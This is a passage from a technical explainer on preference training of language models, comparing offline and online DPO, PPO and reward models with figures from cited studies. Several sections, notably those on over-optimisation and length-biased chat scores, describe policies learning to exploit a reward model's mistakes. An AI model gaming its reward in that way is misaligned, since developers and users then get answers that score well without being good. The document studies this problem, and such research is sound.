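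The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling good answers from bad, so a weakness there does not explain why they wrote worse answers. Judged by their implicit rewards, the offline policies picked the right answer in 60–70% of the original pairs, while the online policies scored below 50%. Among the offline runs, accuracy on the pairs had little relation to the win rate. A developer may therefore be unable to tell from rising classification accuracy during DPO training whether the answers are improving.

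Likelihood displacement helps explain this. It occurred in every run and was steepest in the offline ones. An offline policy can classify a pair correctly by making both answers unlikely and the rejected one even less likely, and the lost probability may go to bad answers outside the pairs. With fresh answers, a bad answer that becomes more likely will soon be sampled, and the preference model can then give it a low score.

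Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a simpler method, fine-tuning on the better of two answers and ignoring the worse one. Training on fresh answers still did better on the other tasks but not on Chat Arena, where static pairs did slightly better at high KL divergence. With this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run. The order of the data therefore seems to matter most when the loss also penalizes rejected answers, as IPO and DPO do.

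Increasing the policy's size to 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between training on static pairs and training on fresh answers only slowly. On two of the three tasks, however, it did much more to close the gap between training on the shuffled online data and the online run. For a big enough model, coverage might explain most of the advantage of training on fresh answers. These 2024 experiments used T5, an older family of models, and are too small to settle what happens at the size of current commercial systems.

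Drawing the static data from near the policy's starting point was one change that did help. Tang and colleagues built pairs from the SFT model and from online policies at 800 and 4,000 training steps.

| Who wrote the two answers | Result of static training |
|---|---|
| SFT model and SFT model (approximately the original pairs) | Among the best |
| SFT model and 800-step policy | Among the best |
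| 800-step policy and 4,000-step policy | Worse |
| 4,000-step policy and 4,000-step policy | Worse |

Which of the top two rows did better depended on the dataset. A large quality gap between the two answers helped little when neither came from the SFT model. Pairs that include the SFT model's answers are on-policy at the start of training, so they allow at least one sound step of improvement. A developer limited to static pairs would do well to generate the answers with the model about to be trained.

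### How much of PPO's lead comes from fresh answers?

Xu and colleagues tested PPO, iterative DPO and plain DPO on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers that Anthropic released. All three methods started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A reward model that had played no part in training then scored the results:

- SFT model: 0.532
- DPO on the static pairs: 0.611
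- iterative DPO: 0.678
- PPO: 0.718

Iterative DPO with a reward model as the labeller closed 0.067 of the 0.107 gap between DPO and PPO, or a little over 60%. Xu and colleagues introduced fresh answers and the reward model in the same step, so this gain is their combined effect. The remaining 0.040 could come from the PPO algorithm itself or from its continuous generation of new answers.

The differences were smaller with other judges. When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, DPO and iterative DPO each won 55 times in 100, and PPO won 57 times. In direct comparisons, PPO beat DPO by 42 to 30, with 28 ties, and beat iterative DPO by 36 to 28. On 100 prompts, two equally good models would produce a split as uneven as 42 to 30 about one time in six. Human raters also preferred PPO to DPO, by 45% to 29%. The order of the methods is fairly consistent,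 but the reward model's scores probably make the improvement from DPO to iterative DPO look more certain than it is.

The differences were far larger in programming, where Xu and colleagues could run each program against test cases and needed no reward model. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, they had each model write 1,000 programs per problem, checked them against the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 15.2% of the problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO reduced it to 3.2% and DPO to 0%. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset itself, and after one pass over them the model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

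The collapse of DPO fits the finding that fixed pairs from other sources are hard to learn from. The result for iterative DPO is harder to explain, because the model ended well below its starting point even though the labels were almost perfect. Iterative DPO also did badly on APPS, another programming benchmark. On the introductory problems, the 34-billion-parameter SFT model scored 38.6%, iterative DPO 34.2% and PPO 44.4%. Part of the reason may be how Xu and colleagues built the APPS pairs. The model made five attempts at each problem, and when all five failed, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer, instead of one the model had written.

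Fresh answers also have an advantage in programming, where running tests on each new program supplies a correct judgement that was not in the original data. A fixed reward model can only extrapolate from old judgements, so the gain on CodeContests is a poor guide to what fresh answers would add in ordinary conversation.

Before Xu and colleagues tuned PPO, it improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. A basic implementation with a batch size of 64 scored 0.706 on HH-RLHF, well above the SFT model, but it cut the score on the introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Putting the differences between actual and expected rewards on a common scale brought the APPS score back to 38.1%. Much larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, even the tuned version scored slightly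 below the SFT model, at 29.4% against 30.0%.

### How often must the answers be renewed?

Later work from Meta suggests that the DPO loss can handle exact right-or-wrong feedback, despite the CodeContests result. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems, with a program to check the final answers. DPO on fresh answers did as well as a dedicated reinforcement-learning algorithm.

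They were mainly interested in timing. They kept one copy of the model for writing answers and another for training, and varied how many training steps passed before they updated the writing copy to match the trained one. In the offline version they never updated it, so all the answers came from the starting model. In the fully online version they updated it after every step. The checking program labelled the answers in every version of the mathematics runs, and a fixed reward model labelled them in every version of a second experiment, on ordinary chat prompts. This comparison is cleaner than either of the earlier ones because, within each experiment, the source of the labels and the DPO loss stay the same. Even the offline pairs start out on-policy, so the versions differ mainly in the age of the answers.

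The comparison used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm related to PPO. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average, so it doesn't need a value function.

| Training method | Math500, % correct | AlpacaEval win rate, % | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
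| DPO, answers never renewed | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, renewed every 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO, renewed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, renewed every 5 steps | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, renewed every step | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, renewed every step | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

The Math500 column comes from models trained on mathematics, and the other two columns come from models trained on chat. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both use a language model to judge answers to general instructions. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for answer length.

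In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, renewing the answers during training raised the score by about five points over fixed pairs, and renewing them every 100 steps worked as well as renewing them every step. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the differences among the renewed versions mean little. In chat the improvement was much larger, but renewing only every 100 steps made training unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, which training went through in 32 steps, so 100 steps meant about three passes over the same prompts with answers from an outdated model. How stale an answer can be therefore depends on the task and the training settings. Some delay was harmless, though, both in the mathematics runs and in Tang and colleagues' light shuffling.

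The chat scores call for some caution because the reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and the models trained on fresh answers learned to write them. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to limit this effect by selecting models on a length-adjusted score, but they acknowledge that some exploitation of the reward model may remain. Online training on chat prompts alone made the model better at what the reward model rewarded but cut its Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. When Lanchantin and colleagues mixed mathematics and chat prompts in one run, the model improved at both.

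### Why later rounds can teach more than the first

Suppose that the best replies to the bathroom prompt mention the slot on the outside of the lock, and that the starting model mentions it in 1% of its answers. If a labeller compares random pairs of these answers, only about 2% of the pairs will contain one answer that mentions the slot and one that doesn't. Labels on the other 98% can't show that the slot matters. If a first round of training raises the share of answers that mention the slot to 20%, then 32% of the pairs in the next batch will contain the contrast, so each new label is far more likely to show that the slot matters.

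*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, published in January 2026, formalizes this idea as a theorem. It treats coverage as something that changes during training, whereas earlier theory mostly treated it as a fixed property of the starting model. Each sufficiently large batch of labelled answers brings the policy closer to the best one, which improves its coverage, so the next batch yields a smaller error.

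The proof concerns a simplified kind of policy, which multiplies the starting model's probabilities by an exponential function of a fixed list of features. Let ε be the acceptable error in the policy's parameters and R the greatest distance that the parameters may have to travel. Let C measure how badly the most distant policies cover the differences that matter among the best policy's answers. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the numbers of labelled pairs are

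static pairs from the starting model: at least C / ε²

renewed pairs: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R / ε)

With R = 5, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 100 million static pairs and 250,000 renewed ones. The starting model's poor coverage increases the number of pairs both methods need, because the first batch must contain some useful contrasts. With static pairs, it also multiplies the number needed for precision. Renewed pairs avoid this because the policy is writing informative answers by the time precision matters. The analysis suggests collecting more labels at the beginning, when coverage is bad, and again at the end, when the aim is precision.

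The static figure comes from a worst case constructed for the proof, so the ratio of 400 to 1 is not a forecast for any real model. The theorem also assumes that the labels on every new batch follow people's true preferences, as in iterative DPO with human labellers. If a fixed reward model supplies the labels instead, the policy converges on that model's preferences, including its mistakes. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about PPO with a fixed reward model.

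The accompanying experiments did use fixed reward models, and the gains were more modest. On summaries of Reddit posts, a 1.4-billion-parameter model went through five rounds of on-policy DPO, while a second copy made five passes over the first round's data. The on-policy model made large gains, while the other levelled off early and began to get worse after its first pass. In a chat experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate started at 32.0%. Three passes of off-policy DPO raised it to 41.3%. On-policy DPO reached 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three. It was behind the off-policy version at first and pulled ahead only with more rounds, as the theory would suggest.

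Repeated rounds risk applying the same reward again and again if each one measures drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original reference model. In the earlier bathroom example, with scores of 2.0 and 0.6 and β at 1, the best policy gave answer A a probability of 0.904. After five rounds, each measured from the previous policy, that probability would be 0.9996, and answer B would almost never appear. The 2026 experiments included one such method, REBEL, whose AlpacaEval win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that corrected for the repeated reward was still improving in the fifth round.

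### Answers the model never tries

Sampling from the current policy is a passive way to explore, because the policy learns about an unusual answer only if it happens to write one. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can take impractically long. In their example, there are two possible answers, and the starting model almost never gives the better one. When β is small, the best policy would switch to the better answer, but online DPO does not learn to favour it until it appears in a sample.

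For β below about 0.087, they show that online DPO can stay clearly worse than the best policy for as many as ½ × exp(1/(8β)) rounds, with one labelled pair in each round. That is only about six rounds at β = 0.05, but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. Offline DPO and iterative DPO have the same problem. Fresh answers do not solve it because they come from the same model, which rarely produces the good answer.

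Xie and colleagues propose XPO, which makes the policy explore deliberately. In each round, the current policy writes one answer, the reference model writes another, and a person or an AI system labels the pair. XPO then applies the DPO loss to all the pairs so far, with an extra term that lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. This shifts probability to other answers, so the policy becomes more likely to produce ones that the reference model seldom writes. If labellers dislike these answers, the DPO part of the loss makes such answers less likely in later rounds.

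XPO has a guarantee that holds even when the starting model covers the good answers poorly, provided the problem meets certain technical conditions on exploration. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other forms of iterative DPO with significantly fewer preference labels. Both the guarantee and the experiment depend on getting feedback about the new answers. Deliberate exploration looks riskier with a fixed reward model, because it pushes the policy towards the answers on which the reward model was trained least.

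*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* uses a different method for the same purpose. Half the answers come from the policy itself and half from a sampling plan drawn up before training, which spreads the comparisons evenly over the relevant features. In theory, two rounds are then enough, whatever the starting model's coverage. The plan requires a separate calculation for every prompt and a known list of features, so for now the method is mainly a proof that well-chosen prepared data could replace some exploration.

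### When static pairs may be enough

Training on fresh answers adds less when the static data already contain the answers that the reward model scores highest. Tang and colleagues note that *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* found no clear gain from online training in that situation. This may partly explain the Chat Arena result, where imitating the preferred answers in the static pairs worked as well as online training, although Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

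More recently, *OffSeeker* (2026) argues that offline training on static data is sufficient for research agents, which are language models that search for information over many steps and then write up what they find. Fresh attempts are especially expensive for these agents because each one may involve a long series of searches. However, *OffSeeker*'s preference pairs come from the fine-tuned model itself, so the static data are also on-policy at the start of training. This is the kind of static data that worked best for Tang and colleagues.

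*OffSeeker* is therefore evidence that training can work without repeatedly renewing the model's answers in one expensive type of task. It doesn't support the cheaper practice of downloading pairs written by another model, nor does it establish that one batch of a model's own answers is enough in general. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs used such a batch and finished about five points behind the renewed versions in mathematics and much further behind in chat.

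## What does a separate reward model add?

A separate reward model can lead to a better policy, even though it adds no human judgements to the pairs it learns from. This is because it usually ranks unfamiliar answers more accurately than a DPO-trained policy does, and perhaps also because judging answers is easier to learn than writing them. Developers can also use a reward model to score answers to new prompts, and they can train one for helpfulness and another for safety. The main drawback is that a policy trained for long enough against a fixed reward model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, though training directly on static pairs doesn't avoid this problem either.

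### How the same pairs can teach more

Swamy and colleagues try to explain why RLHF usually does better than training directly on preference pairs, even though passing the pairs through a reward model can only lose information.

They first reproduced the gap with Pythia, a family of small open models, on summarising Reddit posts. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. The online version used online DPO, in which the reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post. GPT-4o judged the online version's summaries better, although both versions took the same number of training steps. The difference in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the human judgements. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with DPO on the same pairs, so the reward model had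 evidently learned something from them that the policy had missed.

The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues suggests that the freshness of the answers matters. Swamy and colleagues reply that freshness doesn't explain the improvement, because a reward model trained on the old pairs labels all the answers. With unlimited computing power, a developer could work out the best policy for that reward model without sampling from the policy.

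Swamy and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that online training doesn't help merely by supplying more examples. They then built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's answers alone, with GPT-4o as the labeller. An online round after DPO still improved the policy, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come just from reward models being better at learning from a wide mix of answers.

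Their own explanation is that judging is often simpler than generating. They give the example of a maze, where a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, which some examples of successful routes can teach. A guide has to know which way to turn at every point, and so needs examples from all over the maze. If people choose between summaries by a fairly simple rule, a reward model may learn it from a modest number of pairs, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that scores well under that rule. RLHF therefore considers only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies.

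Swamy and colleagues' argument assumes that neural networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. They need this assumption because every policy corresponds to a reward function and vice versa, so if both networks can express the same functions, DPO has no more candidates to choose from than the reward model does. They support the assumption with earlier research on deep learning but don't prove it for reward models. They do prove that if a developer restricts the reward model to simple functions, RLHF finds the policy that best fits the pairs among those that are optimal for such functions, provided the policy can represent the optimum exactly. Nobody knows a practical way to impose the same restriction on DPO directly.

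The explanation predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as generating, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which are so short that writing one should be about as easy as judging one. Online training then improved on DPO by about one percentage point at best.
- They replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. A judge has to know the reference summary of every post, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it out. Online training brought no improvement, while a second pass of ordinary DPO helped slightly.

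The gap should also close with unlimited pairs, because the data would then show the policy what to do in every situation.

Both tests came out as predicted, but other explanations would also fit the results. Two-word summaries leave the policy little room to stray from the answers in the data, so poor coverage would matter less. A reward model that must memorise a reference summary for every post is probably a poor one, and a poor reward model wouldn't help whichever explanation is right. All the experiments also used one task and small models. RLHF's advantage could plausibly come from judging a summary being easier than writing one, and this explanation has held up in more tests than the others, but the evidence for it is indirect.

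### Explicit and implicit rewards

A policy trained with DPO also scores answers, through its implicit reward. Researchers can therefore give the same pairs to an explicit reward model and to a DPO policy and see which ranks answers better.

Tang and colleagues found that separate preference models reached 70–90% accuracy on the training pairs, while policies of the same size, trained with IPO on static pairs, peaked at about 70%. The comparison is a little unfair because the preference models read both answers together, whereas a policy's implicit reward scores each answer alone. Swamy and colleagues removed that difference and still found that explicit reward models were more accurate on held-out pairs than reward models built from a policy's token probabilities. Subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities, as DPO does, lowered accuracy further.

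Held-out pairs resemble the training data, but the answers a policy writes later in training may not. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested both kinds of reward on less familiar data. They trained three models, of 2 and 7 billion parameters, on one preference dataset at a time and tested each on five others. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two kinds performed about equally, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons. The implicit reward was about 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 at worst.

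The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model shows the pattern most clearly. After training on HH-RLHF, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward each ranked 70.8% of that dataset's held-out pairs correctly. On the other datasets, the explicit model averaged 64.1% and the implicit reward 59.7%. The implicit reward also did worse when Lin and colleagues changed only the model that had written the answers, or only the source of the prompts. After training on conversations from Chat Arena, however, the implicit reward was about one point more accurate than the explicit model on two of the five unfamiliar datasets.

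### Why the wording matters

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to the way each kind of reward learns from a pair. An explicit reward model first turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and then computes a score from it. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. If training changes only the final layer, one step on a pair changes the score of some other answer by approximately

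η × g × h(other) · ( h(preferred) − h(rejected) )

where h is the representation, the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, η is the learning rate, and g is the probability that the reward model currently assigns to the wrong choice. The score rises if the other answer's representation is closer to the preferred answer's than to the rejected one's. The exact words matter only through the representations.

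An implicit reward depends directly on an answer's exact wording. Suppose the preferred answer about the bathroom lock says to turn the slot with a coin. DPO makes "coin" more probable at that point in the sentence. Since the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, equally good words such as "penny" can become less probable. A reply that gives the same advice in different words may then score lower than before.

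Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers that agreed, marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so training had made the implicit rewards score the wrong paraphrase higher.

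The effect was smaller with realistic data. The table gives average accuracy for six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, in which training could change every layer.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model, % | Implicit reward, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same test pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
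| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models handled new wording better than the implicit ones, but not new subjects, and after training on chat they were clearly worse at mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. The implicit reward's advantage on new subjects may not be reliable, though. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on the same chat dataset, and its explicit version ranked 83% of a set of reasoning pairs correctly, compared with 72% for the implicit one.

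Razin and colleagues also reject the idea that implicit rewards are less accurate because a policy has to learn to generate good answers as well as judge them. They prove that a policy can rank correct answers above incorrect ones by a margin of δ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is 1 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a model that started with a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of writing a correct answer would still almost never write one.

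They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit reward of a 1-billion-parameter model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model, but the same 1-billion-parameter model failed to write a single correct route.

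Razin and colleagues accept that simpler judging may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO. But their result weakens one piece of Swamy and colleagues' evidence, that implicit rewards are less accurate because a policy is more complicated to learn than a reward model. It also fits Tang and colleagues' finding that a policy's accuracy on preference pairs had little relation to the quality of its answers.

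### What developers can do with a separate scorer

A developer can use a reward model on prompts that nobody has labelled. Lin and colleagues trained their reward models on one dataset and then improved the policy by running iterative DPO on prompts from another source. The extra prompts in Swamy and colleagues' experiment hardly helped, perhaps because they were the same kind of posts as those in the labelled data. Unlabelled prompts are presumably more useful when they differ from the labelled ones, but the reward model is also less reliable on such prompts. A developer can also use the reward model to pick the best of several answers without changing the policy.

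Separate reward models can also keep different goals apart. A single mark on a preference pair combines helpfulness and safety, so the labeller must decide how to balance them. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked labellers to rank the same answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

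An ordinary reward model has no natural zero, but a safety limit needs one. Dai and colleagues therefore added a term to the cost model's loss that pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The policy then has to solve

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to: average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

where both averages are over the policy's own answers, and a larger d makes the limit stricter. To train the policy, they turned the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

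minimise over the policy, maximise over λ ≥ 0: −(average of R) + λ × (average of C + d)

The program alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit, which gives safety more weight, and falls when the answers are safe enough, which gives helpfulness more weight. Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and a more cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The first answer scores higher at λ = 0.5, by 2 to 1.5, but the cautious one scores higher at λ = 1, by 2 to 1.

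Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, in three rounds with new labels each time. The share of harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the final model as more helpful. Much of this improvement may have come from the new labels and from prompts designed to expose weaknesses. Their comparison of the adjustable weight λ with seven fixed values is more informative about the method itself. Extreme fixed values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even moderate ones did worse than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4.

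Asking separate questions also made the labels more consistent. Labellers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. However, the method limits only the average cost, so a few very harmful answers can pass if enough others are very safe. Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the cost of every answer but considered this too difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning.

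A developer can also test a reward model before any policy learns from it. Dai and colleagues' cost model identified safe and unsafe answers with 96% accuracy in the first round and 85% in the second, after the researchers added harder prompts. Lin and colleagues tested reward models on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs. An explicit reward model trained on Chat Arena conversations chose the better answer in only 38% of the safety pairs, which is worse than guessing. One trained on HH-RLHF, which includes judgements of harmlessness, chose correctly in 74%. A developer who saw the 38% result would know not to use that reward model for safety training. The implicit reward of the policy trained on the same conversations was even less accurate, at 33%, but a developer can only measure an implicit reward after training the policy.

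### When the policy exploits the scorer

Over-optimisation is difficult to measure with human labellers because researchers need many judgements as the policy changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

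They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy's answers against each proxy and tracked its proxy and gold scores. Some runs trained the policy with PPO. Others used best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With more optimisation, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

Simple formulas fit the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

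best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

where α describes the early improvement and β how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. (This β is unrelated to the price of drift in the RLHF objective.) With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. When d is 3, or about 22,000 answers, the gold score is down to 0.75. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

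Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could train against them for longer before quality declined. More preference pairs also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many pairs improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same pairs four times instead of once made no difference to it.

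Random errors in the proxy explain only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, where the gold score is normally distributed with a variance of 3 and the noise is normally distributed with a variance of 1. An answer that the proxy scores 4 points above average then has an expected gold score only 3 points above average, because selecting for high proxy scores also selects for positive errors. But the gold score would still rise with the proxy score, so something else must make it fall.

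A likely cause is that the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate on the policy's current answers as training continued, which they consider a partial explanation for over-optimisation. Each update also favours the answers with the highest scores, including any that the reward model overrates. New human judgements of the current answers could correct these errors, but a fixed reward model keeps making them.

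The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also compared best-of-n with PPO and found that different methods can need very different amounts of KL divergence for the same improvement. This is a reason to be cautious about Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training at equal divergence, but not about the higher peaks that online training reached.

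The exact curves may not apply to human labellers. The gold model was a network of the same type as the proxies, and it labelled every pair consistently, which people don't do. The models were also from the GPT-3 generation. But the rise and fall appeared again in Tang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, which used different models, data and training methods.

### Does training on pairs avoid the problem?

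DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, because a fixed set of pairs is also an imperfect stand-in for what people want. The policies that Tang and colleagues trained on static pairs over-optimised, and the DPO model in the 2026 summarisation experiment on coverage got worse with further passes over the same pairs. With or without a separate reward model, a developer needs someone or something that played no part in the training to judge the policy's own answers.

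### How much does a better reward model help?

Lin and colleagues tested whether a more accurate scorer produces a better policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with DPO and then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts. They labelled the new answers with a separate reward model in one version and with the DPO policy's own implicit reward in the other. The table shows how often the resulting model's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

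| Scorer | Starting model, % | After DPO, % | After round 1, % | After round 2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.9 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Implicit reward | 5.9 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 11.1 |

Both scorers were trained on the same original pairs, and both versions trained on fresh answers, so this experiment isolates what a separate reward model adds better than most. Using the explicit model raised the DPO result by 3.8 points, while using the implicit reward raised it by 1.0. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. The experiment covers only one small model and one benchmark, but its result agrees in direction with the tests of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

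A bigger reward model doesn't always help. Gao and colleagues found that larger ones led to higher gold scores on a broad range of instructions. In Swamy and colleagues' summarisation experiments, however, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear gain. Judging short summaries may not require a large network. Picking from a limited number of samples also optimises less strongly against the reward model than long training does, so the model's mistakes have less effect.

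Training also depends on how widely a reward model spaces its scores. Two reward models can rank every pair in the same order, while one gives the answers to a prompt clearly different scores and the other gives them nearly equal ones. Razin and colleagues cite their earlier proof that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when the scores for a prompt hardly vary, because the policy then gains little from changing its answers. In their 2025 experiments, explicit reward models spaced the scores more widely than implicit ones in every test category, including mathematics and code, where the implicit ones had been more accurate after training on chat.

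## What do new human judgements add during training?

New human judgements can correct a reward model's mistakes about kinds of answer that the policy began to write only during training. An experiment at Anthropic in 2022 suggests that labels on answers from newer models help more than the same number of labels on answers from an old one. Meta kept collecting labels while it trained Llama 2 and Llama 3, but neither case shows how much of the improvement the labels caused. Another model can label many of the new answers, so people don't have to judge every one. New judgements can also make a model worse if people reward the wrong thing, which seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2025.

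### Which mistakes new labels can correct

A developer who renews the labels repeats four steps:

1. Labellers talk to the current policy, or to several recent versions of it, and compare its answers.
2. The developer adds these comparisons to the old ones.
3. The developer retrains the reward model on the combined data and trains a new policy against it. In iterative DPO, the new pairs can train the policy directly.
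4. The new policy replaces the old one in the labellers' interface, and the cycle starts again.

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "online RLHF" only for training during which the developer can collect more preference data. By that definition, the online runs of Tang and colleagues and of Swamy and colleagues count as offline, because a model trained on the original pairs labelled all the new answers. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues for collecting more preference data because fixed pairs have limited coverage.

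Suppose training has taught the policy to add a long list of safety warnings to its answer about the bathroom lock, and none of the original pairs contained such a list. The reward model gives the padded answer 5.0 and the plain one 2.0, which predicts that 95% of people would choose the padded answer. In fact, 80% would choose the plain one. Generating more padded answers can't expose the error, because the same reward model scores them all. Once enough labellers have compared the two, the reward model's loss is lowest when the plain answer scores about 1.4 points higher. At β = 1, the best policy for the old scores makes the ratio of the padded answer's probability to the plain one's 20 times what it is under the reference model. With the corrected scores, that ratio is a quarter of what it is under the reference model.

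If the reward model already scores good answers highly but the policy rarely produces them, more training may be enough without new labels. New labels also can't correct a mistake that the labellers make themselves.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic ran this cycle, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked with a model and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two answers. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. They made about 162,000 comparisons in three batches.

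| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Model before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Bai and colleagues wanted the third batch because their reward models became unreliable at high scores. They had split the first two batches in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one reward model while using the other as a check. The two reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other. They attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers. An RLHF model could supply such answers because it had learned to write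 ones that score well.

In each round, they trained a new reward model and a new policy on all the data so far instead of continuing with the previous ones. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they also gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once. The new comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with the crowdworkers on 74% of held-out pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third.

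Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the third batch to earlier ones. But those policies had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one reward model on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the first batch, and another on an equally large mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each batch. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixture's reward model.

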